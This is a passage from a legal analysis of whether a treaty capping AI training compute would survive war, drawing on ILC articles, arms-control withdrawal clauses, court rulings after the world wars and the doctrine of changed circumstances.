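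The cap is more difficult. The best legal argument for it in this scenario is that the duty continues towards neutral parties such as Brazil or Japan. If it does, it restrains both belligerents in practice, even if they have suspended it between themselves. Brownlie quotes the British lawyer Cecil Hurst, who argued in 1921 that multilateral treaties with neutral parties must be treated differently from treaties whose parties are all at war.

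Hurst's common examples, however, were conventions on post, telegraphs and public health, which a state could honour with little risk of losing a war. A government could cite two dissenting judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice, who wrote in 1923 that a state may temporarily depart from a treaty when national defence requires it, even if the treaty has no such exception. Although a dissent is weak authority, many defence ministries would take the same view.

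The result depends largely on which of the older theories a judge brings to Article 6. A judge who asks what the parties intended will probably keep the cap, since each state accepted a burdensome limit in return for everyone else's, while one who asks whether the cap is compatible with wartime policy will be inclined to believe the government that says it isn't. Zrilič notes that the Commission combined the two approaches, but it did not say which prevails when they conflict. The argument from the parties at peace looks stronger, but an adviser could not promise that a tribunal would accept it.

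### Are the factors too open?

Zrilič mainly complains that arbitrators can take whatever suits them from the articles. In *Guris*, a Turkish company sought compensation under a Turkey-Syria treaty after armed groups looted and seized its cement plants in the Syrian civil war. Syria replied that the war had suspended the treaty. The arbitrators rejected this argument because Syria had never given notice. They added that the treaty had clauses on protection and war losses, and that the articles' annex lists agreements on private rights.

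Zrilič faults them for considering only one Article 6 factor, the treaty's subject matter, and ignoring the scale and length of the fighting and Turkey's alleged part in it. They also overlooked the possibility that only some clauses had lapsed. On the question of notice, Zrilič relies on the UN Secretariat's 2005 study of practice and doctrine, *The effect of armed conflict on treaties*, which treated the lack of a duty to notify as perhaps the most important difference between the effects of war and the ordinary grounds for ending a treaty.

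In that case the open wording favoured the treaty. Other arbitrators could use the same wording to release a state from a compute cap, by stressing the intensity of the war and ignoring how many parties were at peace.

Governments had raised related objections in 2011. According to the UN Secretariat's summary of that debate, some delegates thought the "law-making" category was so vague that it could cover every existing treaty. Others would have preferred to examine specific provisions rather than classify whole treaties. One comment was that the Commission should have looked beyond the practice of the United States and Britain.

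The Commission answered the general point in its commentary on Article 6, explaining that treaties vary too widely for more specific guidelines to be practicable and that it had offered the annex instead. That is a fair defence of a text that has to cover both fishing rights and military alliances, but it does not help much with a treaty that fits none of the twelve categories well. The Commission expected the parties' wartime intentions to be set out in the treaty itself, and it called including such a provision "a practice worth encouraging".

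## Reading the treaty text for clauses on war

Drafters could fill the gap in the model agreement, because Article 4 of the ILC articles gives priority to a treaty's own clauses on war. They would probably borrow from five treaties that ban whole classes of weapons. The two most recent are the Convention on Cluster Munitions (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008) and the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (United Nations, 2017).

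### "Never under any circumstances"

All five begin with an undertaking in nearly the same words, but they differ in the acts they cover and in how a party can leave.

| Treaty | Undertaking in Article 1 | Main acts covered | Notice to withdraw | Does war delay withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | "never in any circumstances" | Development, production, stockpiling | 3 months | No |
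| Chemical weapons, 1993 | "never under any circumstances" | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer, use, military preparations for use | 90 days | No |
| Landmines, 1997 | "never under any circumstances" | Use, development, production, stockpiling, transfer | 6 months | Yes |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | "never under any circumstances" | Use, development, production, stockpiling, transfer | 6 months | Yes |
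| Nuclear prohibition, 2017 | "never under any circumstances" | Development, testing, production, possession, transfer, use, threats of use | 12 months | Yes |

The cap in the model agreement is a plain ban, which forbids an act without mentioning circumstances. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the extra words are not redundant, even though a plain ban has no exception for war either. That treaty plainly bans its nuclear-armed parties from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. But during the negotiations in 1967, American officials told NATO allies that the treaty would no longer be controlling after a decision to go to war. On that reading, allied crews could then have taken over American bombs stored in Europe.

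A government could hardly make the same claim about a promise that applies "under any circumstances". *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the phrase covers wartime as well as peacetime. It adds that the phrase has an established meaning in international law, since the landmine treaty copied it word for word from the chemical weapons treaty.

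The phrase also removes reciprocity as a condition of compliance. When states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, many reserved the right to reply in kind or to ignore the ban when fighting a state that had not joined. In their commentary *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Rietiker and Mohr (2018) conclude that parties to the 2017 treaty are bound even towards non-parties, rebels and terrorists. They also find no exception for self-defence when a state's survival is at stake, a possibility the International Court of Justice had left open in 1996. They wrote for Swiss Lawyers for Nuclear Disarmament, which supports the treaty, but their reading stays close to the text, which also forbids reservations.

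Under this wording, the attacker's failure to join the agreement would not by itself allow the victim in scenario B to exceed the compute cap. Governments would probably find the phrase hardest to accept in this case.

One weakness is that the phrase does not mention war. The International Law Commission considered limiting Article 4 to treaties that "expressly" provide for armed conflict, but left the word out because it considered it redundant. A belligerent's lawyer could therefore argue that general words about circumstances are not a provision on armed conflict. The rest of the landmine treaty weighs against this argument, because its preamble invokes the law of warfare and a withdrawal cannot take effect during a conflict. An AI agreement would have less of this context, since companies train most models in peacetime for civilian customers. Its drafters could remove the doubt by adding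 "including armed conflict".

The phrase covers only the duties it is attached to. In the cluster munition convention, it applies to the bans in Article 1 but not to the Article 4 deadlines for clearing contaminated land. If drafters added it only to the compute cap, whether the register and the inspections survived a war would still depend on the uncertain factors in the ILC articles.

Drafters can also combine it with exceptions. Article 3 of the cluster munition convention lets a party keep a few munitions to train clearance teams and develop counter-measures, but no more than it absolutely needs, and it must report on them every year. Article 21 lets a party's forces fight alongside a non-party that might use cluster munitions, but still forbids the party to develop, acquire or use them itself. An AI agreement could similarly let a party fight beside an ally that trains models above the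 cap. Drafters would then have to decide whether the party may use the ally's models, because a limit on training alone does not prevent that.

### War-deferred withdrawal

None of this wording helps if a party can leave the treaty when war begins. Some treaties therefore delay a warring state's withdrawal until the conflict ends.

The best-known clause delaying withdrawal during war is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians. A party can normally leave a year after giving notice, though no state has ever given notice for any of the four. A party that gives notice during a conflict remains bound until the parties have made peace and finished releasing and repatriating the people the Convention protects. *Article 62* (2017), a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the rule stops a state from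 abandoning its obligations when people most need them.

Under the 1929 Geneva Conventions, a state's withdrawal could not take effect while it was at war, no matter when it had given notice. The 1949 conference asked a committee chairman to improve the wording without changing its substance, but through a drafting slip the new text mentioned only notices given during a conflict. Read literally, it would let a government give notice in January, go to war in June and be free of the conventions the following January with the fighting still going on. The ICRC rejects this reading because it would defeat the purpose of the rule. The 1977 Additional Protocols closed this gap by applying the rule to any state that is in a conflict on the day its withdrawal would take effect.

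The landmine, cluster munition and nuclear prohibition treaties all use this later test. The nuclear treaty is the most useful precedent because its withdrawal clause has the same "supreme interests" ground and 12 months' notice as the model agreement, and adds a rule for war. If the withdrawing state is party to an armed conflict when the 12 months expire, it stays bound until it is no longer party to any armed conflict.

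Small differences in wording could affect when a state is free to leave. Under the cluster munition convention, a withdrawal takes effect only after "the armed conflict" ends, which suggests the conflict under way when the notice period expires. The nuclear treaty refers to "an armed conflict", so a state that ended one war and started another would apparently remain bound. Neither treaty requires the fighting to be between states, so a long campaign against insurgents might also prevent withdrawal. A military power with forces in several countries might never be able to leave.

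These rules also bind only a state that has not left before war begins. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty in 2025, while they were at peace, because they feared a Russian attack. Ukraine was already at war and could not complete a withdrawal, so it claimed to suspend the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision on suspension. A clause that delays withdrawal until a war ends may therefore lead worried governments to leave earlier, and it needs a matching rule on suspension to hold those that stay. The model agreement requires 12 months' notice, which would make an early exit harder to time than under the landmine treaty, which requires six.

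### Absolute bans with an ordinary exit

The biological and chemical weapons treaties have equally strong bans but much weaker limits on withdrawal. Under the withdrawal article on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, war does not delay a party's exit from the chemical treaty. A state that gave notice on 1 January, the first day of a war, would be out by early April.

A state that withdrew from the Chemical Weapons Convention still could not lawfully use chemical weapons, because the withdrawal article preserves duties under other rules of international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol. Customary law also bans their use. An ordinary withdrawal right would do far more damage in the AI agreement, because customary law sets no limit on training compute.

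The United States, Russia and China have joined the biological and chemical weapons treaties but none of the three weapons bans that delay withdrawal during war. That doesn't prove the delay kept them out. The American, British and French governments rejected the nuclear ban because they considered it incompatible with deterrence. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted such a delay in the Geneva Conventions and in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which mainly regulates how armies use weapons such as mines. But the United States and China have not yet accepted one in a ban on developing something they wanted, as the compute cap would require.

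### Does the wording fit a limit on development?

A compute cap limits what states may build rather than what armies may do. This is no legal obstacle, since all five treaties cover weapons development. Article 1 of the biological weapons treaty does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol had already banned, so the article's continuity wording applies only to developing, making and keeping weapons. The major powers accepted that wording, but the Soviet Union still ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty.

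AI's civilian uses weaken the comparison. Landmines have almost no civilian use, so civilians lose almost nothing under a permanent ban. Pathogens and toxic chemicals do have civilian uses, so the treaties on them restrict activities by purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This test would work badly for general-purpose AI, because the same model can help design drugs and break into military networks. The cap avoids this problem by limiting computation regardless of purpose, but that means it also forbids large training runs for good purposes. With "never under any circumstances" in front of it, the cap would forbid them even in a pandemic.

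An absolute ban can also depend on numerical thresholds. The cluster munition convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms, if they also have certain targeting and safety features. Those thresholds mean much the same every year, but the compute cap allows more capable models each year as training methods improve. The parties would need to lower it, possibly during a war. Under the usual rule, which the cluster munition and nuclear treaties both follow, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a belligerent could refuse the lower cap and still comply fully with the old one.

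Some lawyers doubt that absolute bans should extend beyond a small group of weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *What Is Left After Leaving Ottawa?* (2025), two legal officers from Ukraine's defence ministry point out that states had kept "never" bans for weapons of mass destruction until the landmine treaty. They argue that aggressors exploit their victims' treaty commitments, and that careful rules on use can protect civilians without a ban. They cite a Ukrainian order of July 2023 on cluster munitions, which Ukraine never agreed to give up. The order forbade their use in populated areas and required troops to record where they had used them. The officers know of no alleged civilian casualties from Ukrainian cluster munitions since then. This evidence is weak because the order is not public and both officers work for the ministry that issued it.

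Their argument is weaker against a compute cap. If a model that escaped control could cause harm on the scale of a biological weapon, it would belong with the weapons they accept that states have banned absolutely. They also stress that states leaving the landmine treaty remain bound by the 1980 convention's rules on mines, so those states move from a ban to a restriction. A state leaving the AI agreement would face no such restriction.

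### Defence exclusions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a 2024 treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, takes the opposite approach. It excludes national defence entirely, so it contains no limits on military AI that war could suspend. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and their democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use.

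The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that binds member states directly, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the resulting duties fall on companies that put such models on the EU market. A defence ministry that trained one for its own forces would not have those duties.

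Both exclusions stem from limits on the institutions behind them, which need not apply to a new treaty. The Council of Europe's founding statute keeps national defence outside its work, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Negotiators looking for acceptable language could still copy these clauses.

A defence exclusion in the model agreement would defeat the cap in peacetime as well as in war. A ministry could sponsor a training run of any size, and the resulting model would be as dangerous as a civilian one if it escaped. Once fighting began, the government could reclassify commercial runs as defence work without giving notice or waiting for objections. It might also claim that the chips no longer belonged on the register. Negotiators would do better to offer military powers the assurance that their armies can still use any model below the cap.

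### A checklist for a draft AI treaty

1. **Scope.** Look first for exclusions covering defence, national security or research. A training run outside the treaty needs no wartime exception.
2. **Continuity.** Find any reference to armed conflict or "any circumstances", and note whether it covers the register and inspections as well as the cap.
3. **Enemies outside the treaty.** Check whether the cap still applies when the other side has not joined, and whether states can make reservations about this.
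4. **Withdrawal.** Note the length of notice, whether war delays the exit and on which date the state must be at war for the delay to apply.
5. **End of the conflict.** See whether the delay lasts until a ceasefire, a peace treaty or the end of every conflict the state is in.
6. **Suspension.** A rule on withdrawal may not stop a state from suspending. Look for a separate rule, and treat silence as a risk.
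7. **Changes to the cap.** Find out who can lower the threshold during a war and whether a belligerent can refuse the new figure.

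## What national courts decided after the two world wars

National courts provide the fullest record of what happens in wartime to a treaty that has no clause on war. Judges repeatedly had to decide the question in private disputes. A woman married to an enemy citizen inherited land, or a landlord wanted to evict an Italian tenant, and the claim depended on a treaty the two countries had made before the war.

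### The old rule and its first exceptions

*Le Louis*, decided by the High Court of Admiralty in London in 1817, is the usual authority for the old rule that war ends treaties. A British cutter had captured the *Louis*, a French slave ship, off West Africa in March 1816, and a colonial court in Sierra Leone had condemned it. The judge in London, Sir William Scott, reversed that decision because a British statute could not override the rights of foreigners under the law of nations. The International Law Commission quotes his remark that treaties are "perishable things", whose obligations disappear with the first hostility. But Britain and France were at peace when the cutter took the ship, so the result did not depend on the remark.

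The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule six years later, in *Society for the Propagation of the Gospel v. New-Haven* (1823). The Society was an English missionary body that had received land in New Haven, Vermont, in 1761, under British rule. In 1794 the state legislature gave the land to the town to support schools. When the Society sued, the town's lawyer, Daniel Webster, argued that the War of 1812 had ended the treaties of 1783 and 1794, which protected British landowners.

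The justices answered that ending a treaty does not take away property someone already holds under it, just as repealing an inheritance law does not disinherit people who have already inherited. They also thought Webster's rule was too broad, since it would have cancelled the treaty in which Britain recognised American independence. In their view, treaties that create permanent rights, or that provide for war as well as peace, are at most suspended during a war and normally revive afterwards. An English judge reached a similar result in *Sutton v. Sutton* (1830), a case about land that Americans held in England.

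Exceptions like these multiplied. According to *The ILC Draft Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (Ackermann, 2016), the jurist Lassa Oppenheim could report by 1906 that the vast majority of writers had given up the old rule. They still disagreed about which treaties survived.

### Cardozo's compatibility test

Cardozo (1920) gave the most influential answer in *Techt v. Hughes*, a case before New York's highest court. James Hannigan, an American, died in December 1917 owning land in New York City. His daughter Sara Techt had lost her American citizenship under a 1907 law by marrying an Austro-Hungarian citizen. The United States had declared war on Austria-Hungary twenty days before her father died. New York allowed friendly aliens, but not enemy aliens, to inherit land. An 1848 convention, however, allowed Austrian citizens to inherit American land if they sold it within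 two years.

Cardozo held that Techt was an enemy alien under the state's law but could inherit under the convention. The only principle he could find on the subject was that judges should enforce treaty provisions that are compatible with a state of hostilities, unless the government has expressly ended them, and refuse to enforce the others. A provision is incompatible if it conflicts with the nation's policy or safety in wartime. Techt's claim did not conflict with either, because the government already allowed peaceful Austrians to stay in the country and buy and sell property, and inheriting land was no more dangerous than buying it.

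Judges apply this test to each provision separately, so a whole treaty ends only if its parts cannot be separated. Cardozo also warned against judging a treaty by its label. The 1848 convention extended a treaty of commerce, a type of treaty that many writers would have said war suspends or ends, but its rule about inheriting land does not regulate trade between enemies. A judge applying the same approach to the model agreement could set aside the inspections and keep the compute cap, unless the two were inseparable.

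Cardozo was deciding what judges should presume about their own government while it remained silent. The president and Senate could still denounce the treaty, and Congress could pass a law that overrode it in American courts. Cardozo said he was not deciding what states may do in wartime without breaching their duties to other states, so a legal adviser cannot rely on his test alone to show that a belligerent is no longer bound to the other parties by the cap.

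It can also be hard to tell whether a government has been silent. In 1918 Secretary of State Robert Lansing had said that provisions like the one in *Techt* were not in force during the war with Germany and Austria, but Cardozo still treated the question as open. Other American judges were similarly independent. After the First World War, the peace treaties let the victors revive bilateral treaties by notifying the defeated state. Ackermann cites *State v. Reardon*, a 1926 Kansas decision, as an example of American courts holding that treaties with Germany had survived even without such a notice.

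Cardozo supported his test with rules that the Institute of International Law had adopted in 1912. Under those rules, belligerents must keep performing a treaty as far as practicable, but war dissolves political treaties and any treaty related to the cause of the war. This last exception would be a problem for the model agreement, because if one party bombed another's data centre over a suspected illegal training run, the cap would be closely related to the cause of the war.

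### Crossing the border and inheriting land

In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court considered another article of the 1794 treaty that had protected the missionary society. Article III had promised that British subjects and Americans could pass freely between the two countries. Mary Cook, who was born in Scotland, and Antonio Danelon, who was born in Italy, lived on the Canadian side of Niagara Falls and had been crossing the border every day to work until American immigration officers turned them away in December 1927.

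Justice Sutherland held that the War of 1812 had permanently ended that promise. The missionary society's title to its land was a vested right that did not depend on continued peace, whereas the right to cross the border was "wholly promissory and prospective". The right to cross rested on mutual trust, and keeping it in wartime would have made it easier for people to help the enemy. Sutherland did not think it should revive automatically when peace returned, because distrust can long outlast a war.

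Two of Sutherland's arguments would weaken the case that the cap survives a war. The treaty described its first ten articles as "permanent", but Sutherland took this to mean only that they had no fixed end date. By that reasoning, the lack of an end date in the model agreement would not show that the parties meant it to survive a war. Travellers had also kept crossing the border for a century after 1812, but Sutherland gave this no weight because the United States had admitted nearly everyone in that period, with or without a treaty. Similarly, a belligerent that stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP only because it lacked enough chips would not have shown that it still considered itself bound.

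Judges have disagreed about the rest of Article III, which also exempted some Native Americans from customs duties at the border. The International Law Commission cites decisions of 1928 and 1947 in which American courts held that the treaty's protections for individuals had survived the War of 1812. But in *Akins v. United States*, a case about the duty on a Penobscot traveller's boots, the Customs Court relied on *Karnuth* to hold that the war had ended the exemption.

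The U.S. Supreme Court adopted Cardozo's approach in *Clark v. Allen* (1947). Alvina Wagner, a Californian, died in 1942 and left everything to four relatives in Germany. Six relatives in California argued that state law barred the Germans from inheriting. A 1923 treaty allowed Germans to inherit American land, sell it within three years and take the money home. The Court asked whether these rights were "incompatible with national policy in time of war". It held that the right to inherit land survived, but assumed that the right in the same article to sell the land and withdraw the proceeds did not, because wartime law forbade sending money to Germans.

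The government wanted the treaty to survive because the Alien Property Custodian, a wartime official, had taken over the German relatives' rights in the estate, so any land they could inherit would go to the United States. The judgment is good authority for dividing a treaty into parts, but it gives little sign of how the justices would have ruled if the government had wanted the treaty to end.

### The French tenancy cases

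French judges applied a similar test and reached opposite results on the same treaty. A 1930 convention gave French and Italian citizens equal rights as tenants. In *Bussi v. Menetti* (1943), the owner of a house in Avignon gave his Italian tenant notice because he wanted to live there for his health. The trial court ruled for the owner because it thought the outbreak of war with Italy in 1940 had ended the convention. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, disagreed, holding that war alone does not suspend treaties of a purely private nature if they involve no dealings between the enemies and have no connection with the fighting. A court in Grasse followed this reasoning in 1945 and added that economic life must continue during a war in the common interest.

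In 1948 the Cour de cassation's civil chamber, which had decided *Bussi*, reversed its position and concluded that the convention had lapsed with respect to leases. In *Lovera v. Rinaldi* (1949), the court's full assembly held that the convention had lapsed when the war began, because its obligations were incompatible with a state of war. The court took the same view of farm tenancies in 1953. The International Law Commission describes these cases but does not explain the change.

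Senior judges disagreed about whether an Italian's lease in Avignon was compatible with war, even though the convention and the war were the same throughout. An adviser can therefore hardly predict how judges would rule on a limit on frontier AI.

### Multilateral treaties and the letters of 1948

The treaties in these cases each had two parties, whereas the model agreement has many. Courts have generally been more willing to find that multilateral treaties survived war. In *Masinimport v. Scottish Mechanical Light Industries* (1976), a case involving a Romanian trading company, Scotland's Court of Session held that two 1920s agreements on commercial arbitration had survived the Second World War. The judges called them "multipartite law-making treaties". Of the categories in the annex to the ILC articles, this one best fits the compute cap.

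Other courts went less far. In 1971 Italy's Court of Cassation held that the war had suspended one of these arbitration agreements but had not ended it. The highest Dutch court applied a narrower test in 1948, in the case of a man who wanted to marry and objected to a certificate required by a 1905 convention. It held that war could suspend the convention only where its provisions had become untenable, and only for as long as they remained so. That would be a useful test for the cap, although a country at war would find a limit on its AI much harder to tolerate than a rule about marriage certificates.

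The British and American letters of January 1948, which the Commission used to support its law-making category, limited suspension to relations between enemies. In its letter of 7 January, the Foreign Office reasoned that enemies could not carry out such treaties without normal peaceful relations. Its examples included a 1919 convention on air navigation and agreements on post and telegraphs. In the American letter of 29 January, Ernest Gross, the State Department's legal adviser, allowed exceptions even among the other parties if there were "special reasons for a contrary view".

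The British explanation supports keeping the cap in force during war more than the British conclusion does. Countries at war cannot easily run a joint postal service, but each can keep its own training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP without contact with the other. If war suspends obligations because they become impossible to perform, it should suspend the inspections and data exchange but leave the cap binding, even between enemies.

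That argument has an obvious weakness, because both letters dealt with non-political treaties. A government that wanted to exceed the cap would call the cap political, or claim military necessity as a special reason. The Foreign Office also expected a treaty with no neutral parties to be suspended for the whole war, although it knew of no such case. An AI agreement limited to the United States and China would therefore be more fragile than one that also included Brazil and Japan.

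The past conduct of the United States and China does not settle whether war ends treaties. Ackermann quotes a 1958 study that found no conclusive evidence that the United States regarded any treaty as terminated by the Second World War. China declared that all its bilateral treaties with Japan had ended, but this does not show how it viewed multilateral treaties.

### Applying the cases to AI limits

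In these decisions, private rights and acts completed before the war tended to survive, while promises of political or commercial cooperation tended to lapse. Multilateral treaties were at most suspended between enemies. The International Law Commission found a "clear trend" in favour of private rights but admitted that the cases are not entirely coherent.

Inspection most resembles the right to cross the border in *Karnuth*, which suggests that war would suspend access for inspectors who are enemy nationals. But if a party had already sold its surplus chips to a neutral country under the agreement, the missionary society's case suggests that war would not cancel the sale.

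The cap falls between these examples. It is a promise about future conduct, like the right to cross the border, but it does not require contact with the enemy. Once inspectors leave, however, each side has to trust the other to comply, and Sutherland thought war destroyed that kind of trust.

None of these courts enforced an arms limit against a state at war. Upholding a treaty usually did the government little harm, because the dispute was over a plot of land or a tenancy. Most of the judgments came after the fighting had stopped. A judge asked to uphold the AI cap during a war would have to accept the risk of helping the enemy win.

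The case might never reach a judge. Cardozo distinguished a treaty's role as a bargain between states from its role as a source of private rights, and the cap gives private people no property or inheritance to defend in court. A developer who wanted to train a larger model might sue, but would argue that the war had ended the cap.

Even if a court heard the case, the test in *Clark* would favour the government. In the inheritance cases, judges inferred national policy from laws on enemy property and trade. For AI, they could infer it from documents such as Secretary Hegseth's memo of January 2026, which put speed ahead of concerns about imperfect alignment. A government could make the cap incompatible with its wartime policy just by adopting a policy of building larger models. The International Law Commission called national decisions a "problematical source" partly because courts may take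 guidance from the executive. The D.C. Circuit was similarly cautious about overriding the executive when it declined to suspend the Pentagon's measure against Anthropic.

The cases are more useful to an adviser whose government has not yet taken a position. Cardozo thought that, until a government does so, judges should refuse to apply a treaty only as far as "the needs of the occasion" require. On that approach, a ministry that had only barred enemy inspectors could not assume that the cap no longer applied to its laboratories. It would have to make that claim openly, and the other parties could then demand a legal ground that did not depend on its own wartime policy.

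## Checking the lawful ways out

A government that cannot show that war has ended the cap may still have a lawful way out under general treaty law. Article 18 of the ILC articles confirms that a state at war keeps its peacetime grounds for leaving or suspending a treaty. The Commission included it to avoid any implication that armed conflict replaces those grounds with special rules. As Zrilič explains, war can create the circumstances those grounds require, though it is not itself one of them.

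Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can leave or suspend a treaty only in ways that the treaty or the Convention allows. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The United States and China could not agree between themselves to lift the cap. Article 58 lets two parties suspend a treaty between themselves only if this does not affect the other parties' rights, and a model above the cap endangers everyone.

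### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

The model agreement's withdrawal clause follows Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing state need give the other parties and the UN Security Council only three months' notice, but it must describe the extraordinary events on which it relies. Article X lets a party leave "if it decides" that such events have occurred, so the judgement is mostly its own, although others can still object that the events are unrelated to the treaty's subject.

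This ground can cover threats from outside a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When President George W. Bush decided to leave it, he cited possible attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, as Finke recounts. President Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal. A party to the model agreement could similarly cite a non-party's AI breakthrough, or a war in which its enemy was using more advanced models.

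North Korea's exit was much more contentious. In March 1993 it gave notice under Article X, objecting to American military exercises with South Korea and to a demand for special inspections of its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty. In June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

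Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for suspending one, as North Korea did in 1993 with a day left on its notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). If that suspension counted as a revocation, North Korea had to give new notice and could not have left before April 2003. The NPT's parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member. The dispute over the notice period made no practical difference, because North Korea did not test its first bomb until October 2006.

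Withdrawal also doesn't cancel responsibility for earlier violations. Under Article 70, it ends future duties but leaves the legal consequences of past conduct intact. A state that had secretly trained a model larger than the treaty allowed would still have to answer for it after leaving.

In scenarios A and B, a belligerent could probably use the clause lawfully but would have to respect the cap for another 12 months. A government that expects to lose the war before then will look for a faster way out.

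### Fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 is the obvious candidate, but its conditions are strict, and a state has to meet all of them:

1. The circumstances in which the parties made the treaty have changed fundamentally.
2. The parties did not foresee the change.
3. The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
4. The change radically transforms the extent of the duties that remain.
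5. The state relying on the change did not cause it by breaching the treaty or another duty to a party.

The last condition would normally rule out an aggressor, since its attack breaches the UN Charter. A state that meets all five conditions may suspend the treaty instead of leaving it.

The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty because circumstances had changed. In 1961, Iceland agreed with Britain and West Germany that disputes over any further extension of its fishing zone could go to the Court. It extended the zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles in 1972 and argued that changes in fishing had ended the agreements. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the Court held that, to justify ending a treaty, a change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The changes in fishing had not altered Iceland's obligation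 to let the Court hear this kind of dispute.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) concerned a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, citing the fall of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new knowledge of environmental damage. The judges held that the two countries' shared political system had not been an essential basis of an agreement to produce electricity and improve navigation. They also found that lower profits did not radically transform either side's duties, that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses for adapting the project.

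The European Court of Justice was more lenient in *Racke* (1998), a dispute over customs duties on Yugoslav wine. It upheld the European Community's suspension of a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia after fighting began there in 1991, and treated peace as an essential condition of the cooperation. Zrilič thinks Yugoslavia's dissolution may have mattered more than the war. The judges also asked only whether the Community had made an obvious mistake, an easier test to meet than an opposing state would accept.

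### The Load Lines precedent

The nearest precedent for suspending a compute cap involves a limit on how heavily merchant ships could load. The *International Load Line Convention* (1930) required ships on international voyages to carry hull marks showing how low they could safely sit in the water. It had no clause on war. A government could leave on 12 months' notice, and every party had to accept any change to the rules.

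On 9 August 1941, four months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Roosevelt declared that the convention no longer bound the country "for the duration of the present emergency". Francis Biddle, the acting attorney general, had advised him that a treaty ceases to bind when the basic conditions it rests on have essentially changed, and that a country then has an "unquestioned right" to suspend it. The suspension let ships carry more cargo on each voyage, with a smaller margin of safety.

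*The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (1942), a comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, disputed almost every step of this. (The Latin phrase is the older name for the doctrine of changed circumstances.) Biddle had quoted the British lawyer John Fischer Williams but left out his conclusion that a state needs either the agreement of all interested parties or a tribunal's decision. The State Department said eight Latin American parties had agreed to the suspension, but they were only some of the parties. It was also unclear whether the government acted to help shipping at home or to aid Britain, and the convention did not even apply to tankers sailing between American ports.

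In *Revocation proclamation suspending international load lines convention*, Truman later ended the suspension as "no longer necessary or desirable". The episode is a weak legal precedent, but it should worry anyone relying on the compute cap, because Roosevelt set aside a numerical safety limit within two weeks of receiving Biddle's opinion, while the United States was still formally at peace.

Article 31 of the replacement treaty, the 1966 *International Convention on Load Lines*, lets a government suspend all or part of the treaty during hostilities or other extraordinary circumstances that affect its vital interests. The government must give notice immediately, and other parties can still inspect its ships in their ports. A similar clause would make an AI treaty easier to sign, but it would let governments suspend the cap when they were most tempted to break it.

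### Would a war or a breakthrough qualify?

Neither event fits Article 62 easily.

| Condition | War between two parties | A non-party's AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Doubtful, as every negotiator knows that wars happen | Doubtful if negotiators discussed non-parties |
| Essential basis of consent | Peace, probably not; working inspections, perhaps | Plausible |
| Duties radically transformed | Probably not | Probably not |
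| No breach by the state itself | Not met by an aggressor | Usually met |

Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, so the negotiating record matters. Hollis (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, rejects an Article 62 argument for Ukraine's landmine obligations because the negotiators had foreseen that war would tempt states to leave and had written a rule against doing so. The model agreement has no such rule. But if its negotiators had discussed an exception for war and left it out, a belligerent could hardly call the war unforeseen. The "supreme interests" clause would also weaken the belligerent's argument, because the parties had already provided for security emergencies.

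Finke thinks Article 62 is more likely to be satisfied than in most situations if a non-party has a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. This plausibly meets the requirement that the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of consent, since governments might accept a cap only because they believe nobody outside it can overtake them. However, Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of this danger. If negotiators followed that advice and recorded their reasons, they would have foreseen the breakthrough. Article 62 covers only unforeseen changes, so a state would have to use the withdrawal clause and wait out the notice period.

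A party could reply that the negotiators had imagined an outsider slowly buying chips, not one making a sudden advance with a new training method. The Danube judgment makes this argument difficult, because the judges counted even partly foreseen developments against Hungary. But they also relied on the treaty's clauses for adapting the project, and the model agreement has no procedure for adjusting the cap.

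The requirement that a change transform the treaty's duties is the bigger obstacle. The cap requires the same thing before and after a breakthrough, and the breakthrough only makes compliance more burdensome. A government facing defeat would cite a passage in *Fisheries Jurisdiction* where the judges mentioned the traditional view that a change is fundamental if it imperils a state's existence. That is its best argument, but the passage is about how serious a change must be, and Article 62 separately requires that the change transform the duties.

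### Impossibility of performance

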